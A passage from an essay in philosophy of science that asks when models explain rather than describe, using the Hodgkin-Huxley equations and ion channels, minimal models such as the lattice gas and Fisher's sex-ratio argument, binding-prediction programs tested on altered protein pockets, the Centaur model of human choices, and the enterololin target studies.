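Scientists still disagreed about what the ions passed through. In 1966, a session chair at a Biophysical Society meeting told Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong that they could use the word "channel" only if it implied no mechanism. One line of evidence for channels was that a poison, tetrodotoxin, stopped the sodium current but not the potassium current, while another compound did the reverse. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann then pressed a fine glass pipette against a muscle cell and recorded currents that switched on and off in steps, as single channels should. In the 1980s, biologists read the channels' amino acid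 sequences and began to change them one piece at a time.

The potassium channel has four subunits, each with a charged segment that moves outwards when the voltage rises, so the fourth power fits the real structure. The sodium channel also has four such segments, but the power in m³ is three. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the powers for convenience, so anyone who treated them as a discovery in 1952 would have been right about potassium by luck. Craver calls the partial match fortuitous.

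Knowing about the channels also lets researchers answer questions that they can't answer from the equations alone. They can represent tetrodotoxin in the equations by setting gNa to zero, but only after someone has found out what the poison does. They could not have predicted from the equations that this molecule would stop the sodium current, or that changing a particular amino acid would alter that current.

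### Whether the equations already explained the impulse

Craver compares the Hodgkin-Huxley equations with Ptolemy's epicycles, which describe how the planets move but not why. On this view, the 1952 work was a sketch of a mechanism, and biologists turned it into an explanation by adding the missing details about ion channels.

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy replies that the missing detail didn't matter to the question, so the model is an abstraction rather than a sketch. A sketch leaves out details its author would include if they knew them. Levy takes the question to be how events in many gates add up to the behaviour of a whole axon. Answering it requires assuming only that each gate is open or closed, lets one kind of ion through, and responds to the voltage independently of the others.

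One study put the density of sodium channels in the squid axon at 330 per square micrometre. If each has a 10% chance of being open, a square micrometre has about 33 open channels, and chance typically shifts that number by 5 or 6. A millimetre of axon has nearly 500 million channels, of which about 49 million are open, and chance shifts that number by only about 7,000, or 0.014%. The axon's conductance therefore changes smoothly even though each channel flickers at random, and it would do so whatever the channels were made of. Levy adds that recordings from single channels confirmed this picture without any knowledge of their structure.

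Levy is persuasive about what the equations can explain, but less so about what anyone knew in 1952. Hodgkin and Huxley did have some evidence for separate gates. Warming the axon made the conductance rise faster but had little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding any. They had also ruled out one detailed model in which a charged carrier moves sodium across the membrane, because it required an outward current that they never saw. But they wrote that some other carrier remained possible.

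The disagreement shrinks if we apply Kaplan and Craver's requirement to one variable at a time. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the real quantities that C, VNa and the two conductances stood for, and they could shift VNa by changing the sodium outside the axon. No one had identified anything that the variables m, n and h stood for. So in 1952 the equations explained how changes in conductance produce an impulse, but only described how voltage changes the conductance. Hodgkin and Huxley made much the same distinction. They considered it established that simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation" of what they had calculated. Craver, too, accepts that the equations help considerably to explain the impulse when combined with what was known about the membrane.

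### Explanations that leave the parts out

Some models seem to explain a system even though their parts match nothing in the system. In a lattice gas, particles move one step at a time on a grid of hexagons, each in one of six directions, although water molecules do not move on a grid. When particles with zero total momentum collide, their directions turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and some averaging, the result looks remarkably like the flow of a real fluid.

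Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that such "minimal models" explain because physicists can show that most of the details make no difference, not because the models resemble their targets. One way to show this is the renormalisation group, a method that repeatedly replaces small groups of parts with their average and rescales the result. Systems that end up the same form a universality class and behave alike on a large scale, however different their parts. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* extends the argument, holding that scientists often explain a widespread pattern by building a minimal model that shares a universality class with many real systems with very different causes.

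Their second example is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, which produce 160 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. If a son costs more to raise than a daughter, the balance shifts, and the share of daughters becomes

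cost of a son / (cost of a son + cost of a daughter).

If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, two thirds of the young should be daughters. The argument does not depend on how the animal's body determines sex.

Ross (2014) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that neuroscience also has explanations of this kind, and that Kaplan and Craver's requirement wrongly excludes them.

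Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, answers that the lattice gas does share the relevant features of real fluids. In both, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve momentum and the number of particles, and no direction is special. On this view, these features explain the fluids' behaviour, and the renormalisation group is a way of finding them. It shows that the other details are irrelevant, but not why. In many liquid crystals, the molecules are rod-shaped, so direction matters and the ordinary equations of fluid flow fail. Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, likewise argues that Batterman and Rice's account risks reducing to one based on common features.

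This reply can be tested in the lattice gas. Similar rules on a square grid give a flow that depends on direction, so breaking the symmetry spoils the model, much as having rod-shaped molecules stops a real fluid from matching a simple one. But Povich's answer weakens the original requirement. A model then has to represent whatever the phenomenon depends on, which may be a symmetry or a cost instead of a component. Povich concedes that a strictly mechanistic account probably can't cover these cases.

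The right standard therefore depends on what the finding is for. A claim that a drug works by blocking a certain protein needs the strict standard, because the drug will fail if the protein does something else. A claim about why different systems behave alike needs the looser one, because the details of any single system would obscure the answer. Both kinds of claim can concern the same subject. In the epidemic model, the early growth rate follows the same formula whatever the virus is made of, but whether an antiviral drug will slow the epidemic depends on the virus's proteins.

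### A binding site that should no longer bind

Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, which matters for drug design. In a 2025 Nature Communications paper, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether four of these programs had learned why molecules bind. One test case was CDK2, an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. The researchers changed the amino acids lining the pocket in three ways.

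| Replacement | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Remove most of the contacts that hold ATP |
| Phenylalanine, a bulky one | Remove those contacts and fill the pocket |
| Amino acids with very different properties | Change the pocket's shape and chemistry |

The programs mostly kept placing ATP in the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. A program that calculated the forces between the two molecules should have moved the ATP.

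The programs' results can be partly defended, because the programs have to put the molecule somewhere, so a predicted position doesn't imply that it binds. Many also draw on related natural proteins, whose pockets are intact. But a prediction could then depend more on similarity to those proteins than on the contacts in the protein at hand. The test is also limited because the researchers inferred from chemistry what the altered proteins would do and did not make them in a laboratory. ATP might still bind to a pocket lined with glycine. The phenylalanine case is more convincing, because a molecule can't occupy space that is already full.

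This undermines any claim that a correct prediction shows which contacts hold a drug in place, and it gives chemists reason to be cautious when they use these programs to judge the effect of a mutation. It doesn't make the programs less accurate on natural proteins.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on transcripts of 160 experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a task with two. Fine-tuning also made the model's internal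 numbers better at predicting people's brain activity.

Several groups then checked whether Centaur works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also got it to produce reaction times of a thousandth of a second, which no human nervous system could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur did worse, so it was making some use of the instructions. But in some of these tests it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, although a person who had never seen the instructions could hardly have made those choices for the same reasons.

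Centaur's main scores come from predicting each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones, and people often repeat their choices. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate a whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Binz and colleagues had run simulations of this kind on a few tasks, and the results resembled human behaviour. They also present Centaur mainly as a tool for building theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. A second language model suggested a simple rule for how they chose, and the researchers used Centaur to find predictable choices that the rule got wrong. They revised the rule accordingly, and it then predicted about as well as Centaur but was still short enough to read.

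This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to psychologists, and the revised rule is a better candidate for an explanation than the network. The rule specifies which ratings people use and how they combine them, so a researcher could hide some of the ratings and check whether people's choices change as the rule predicts. The criticism still holds against any claim that Centaur itself has the parts of a human mind, because it lacks a limited short-term memory, which is one of the best-established of those parts.

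### An antibiotic and its target

Enterololin is an antibiotic that acts on a narrow group of gut bacteria, including *E. coli*. Denise Catacutan, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues found it by testing 10,747 molecules and described it in Nature Microbiology in 2025. To learn how it worked, they used DiffDock, an AI program that predicts where a small molecule will sit on a protein. Its predictions pointed to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps move fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

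The altered-pocket results are a reason not to trust such a suggestion by itself, and Catacutan and colleagues tested it in bacteria. They grew bacteria in the presence of the drug until resistant ones appeared, then sequenced their DNA. The mutations fell mostly in *lolC* and *lolE*, two of the genes for the suggested target, LolCDE. The researchers also reduced the expression of the target's genes. If the drug acts on LolCDE, less of it should be enough to stop the growth of cells that have less LolCDE, and these experiments again supported LolCDE as the target.

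The two tests complement each other because either result alone could have another explanation. Resistance mutations can also arise in genes unrelated to the target, such as genes for pumps that expel drugs, and a cell weakened by a missing protein may be more sensitive to many poisons. An alternative explanation for both results is much harder to find. Such tests are far easier in bacteria than in the animals needed to check the target of rentosertib, the lung drug, because bacteria produce resistant mutants on their own.

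There is strong evidence that the drug targets LolCDE, but weaker evidence for the exact binding position that DiffDock predicted. A direct image of the drug attached to LolCDE would test that position better. Researchers could also enter the resistant bacteria's proteins into DiffDock and see whether it predicts weaker or different binding.

### Breaking the same part twice

The three studies suggest a short procedure for checking a part:

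1. Name one part of the model, the part of the system it stands for, and what that part does.
2. Disable it in the model, and write down what should change and what should stay the same.
3. Disable the matching part of the system, and confirm that it really is disabled.
4. Compare the results, then repeat the test with a part that should make no difference.

In the case of the nerve impulse, the same part can be disabled in both the model and the system. When the potassium conductance is set to zero in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, with their standard constants, the voltage doesn't return to rest after an impulse. It settles about 65 mV above rest, where a small remaining sodium current balances the leak current. When Ichiji Tasaki and Susumu Hagiwara put a compound that blocks the potassium current inside a squid axon, the impulse stretched into a long plateau. The match supports the idea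 that a separate potassium pathway ends the impulse, but it doesn't show what the pathway is made of.

Later experiments also linked h, the variable that shuts off the sodium current, to a physical part that biologists could disable and restore. If h stays at 1 in the equations, the current remains on for as long as the voltage is raised. Armstrong found that protein-cutting enzymes inside the axon had this effect, and proposed that a ball on a chain swings in to plug the open channel. Other researchers traced the plug to three amino acids on a loop of the sodium channel. Replacing them stopped the channel from shutting off, and adding a short protein fragment containing the same three amino acids made it shut off again, though with different timing.

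With a large network, researchers often can't complete the first step, because nobody knows which part of the system a given part of the network represents. They can still test a feature of the whole network, as Centaur's critics did with memory. For a minimal model, the feature to break is the one it shares with the system, such as the symmetry of the lattice gas.

A machine can carry out much of the procedure. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built to study yeast, tested rival hypotheses about what particular genes do. It chose experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Many of the experiments compared the growth of normal yeast with that of strains missing one gene. But yeast can have several genes for the same job, so a strain may grow almost normally even if the missing gene does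 what the hypothesis says. A researcher who sees no change should also disable the likely substitute genes before rejecting that part of the model.
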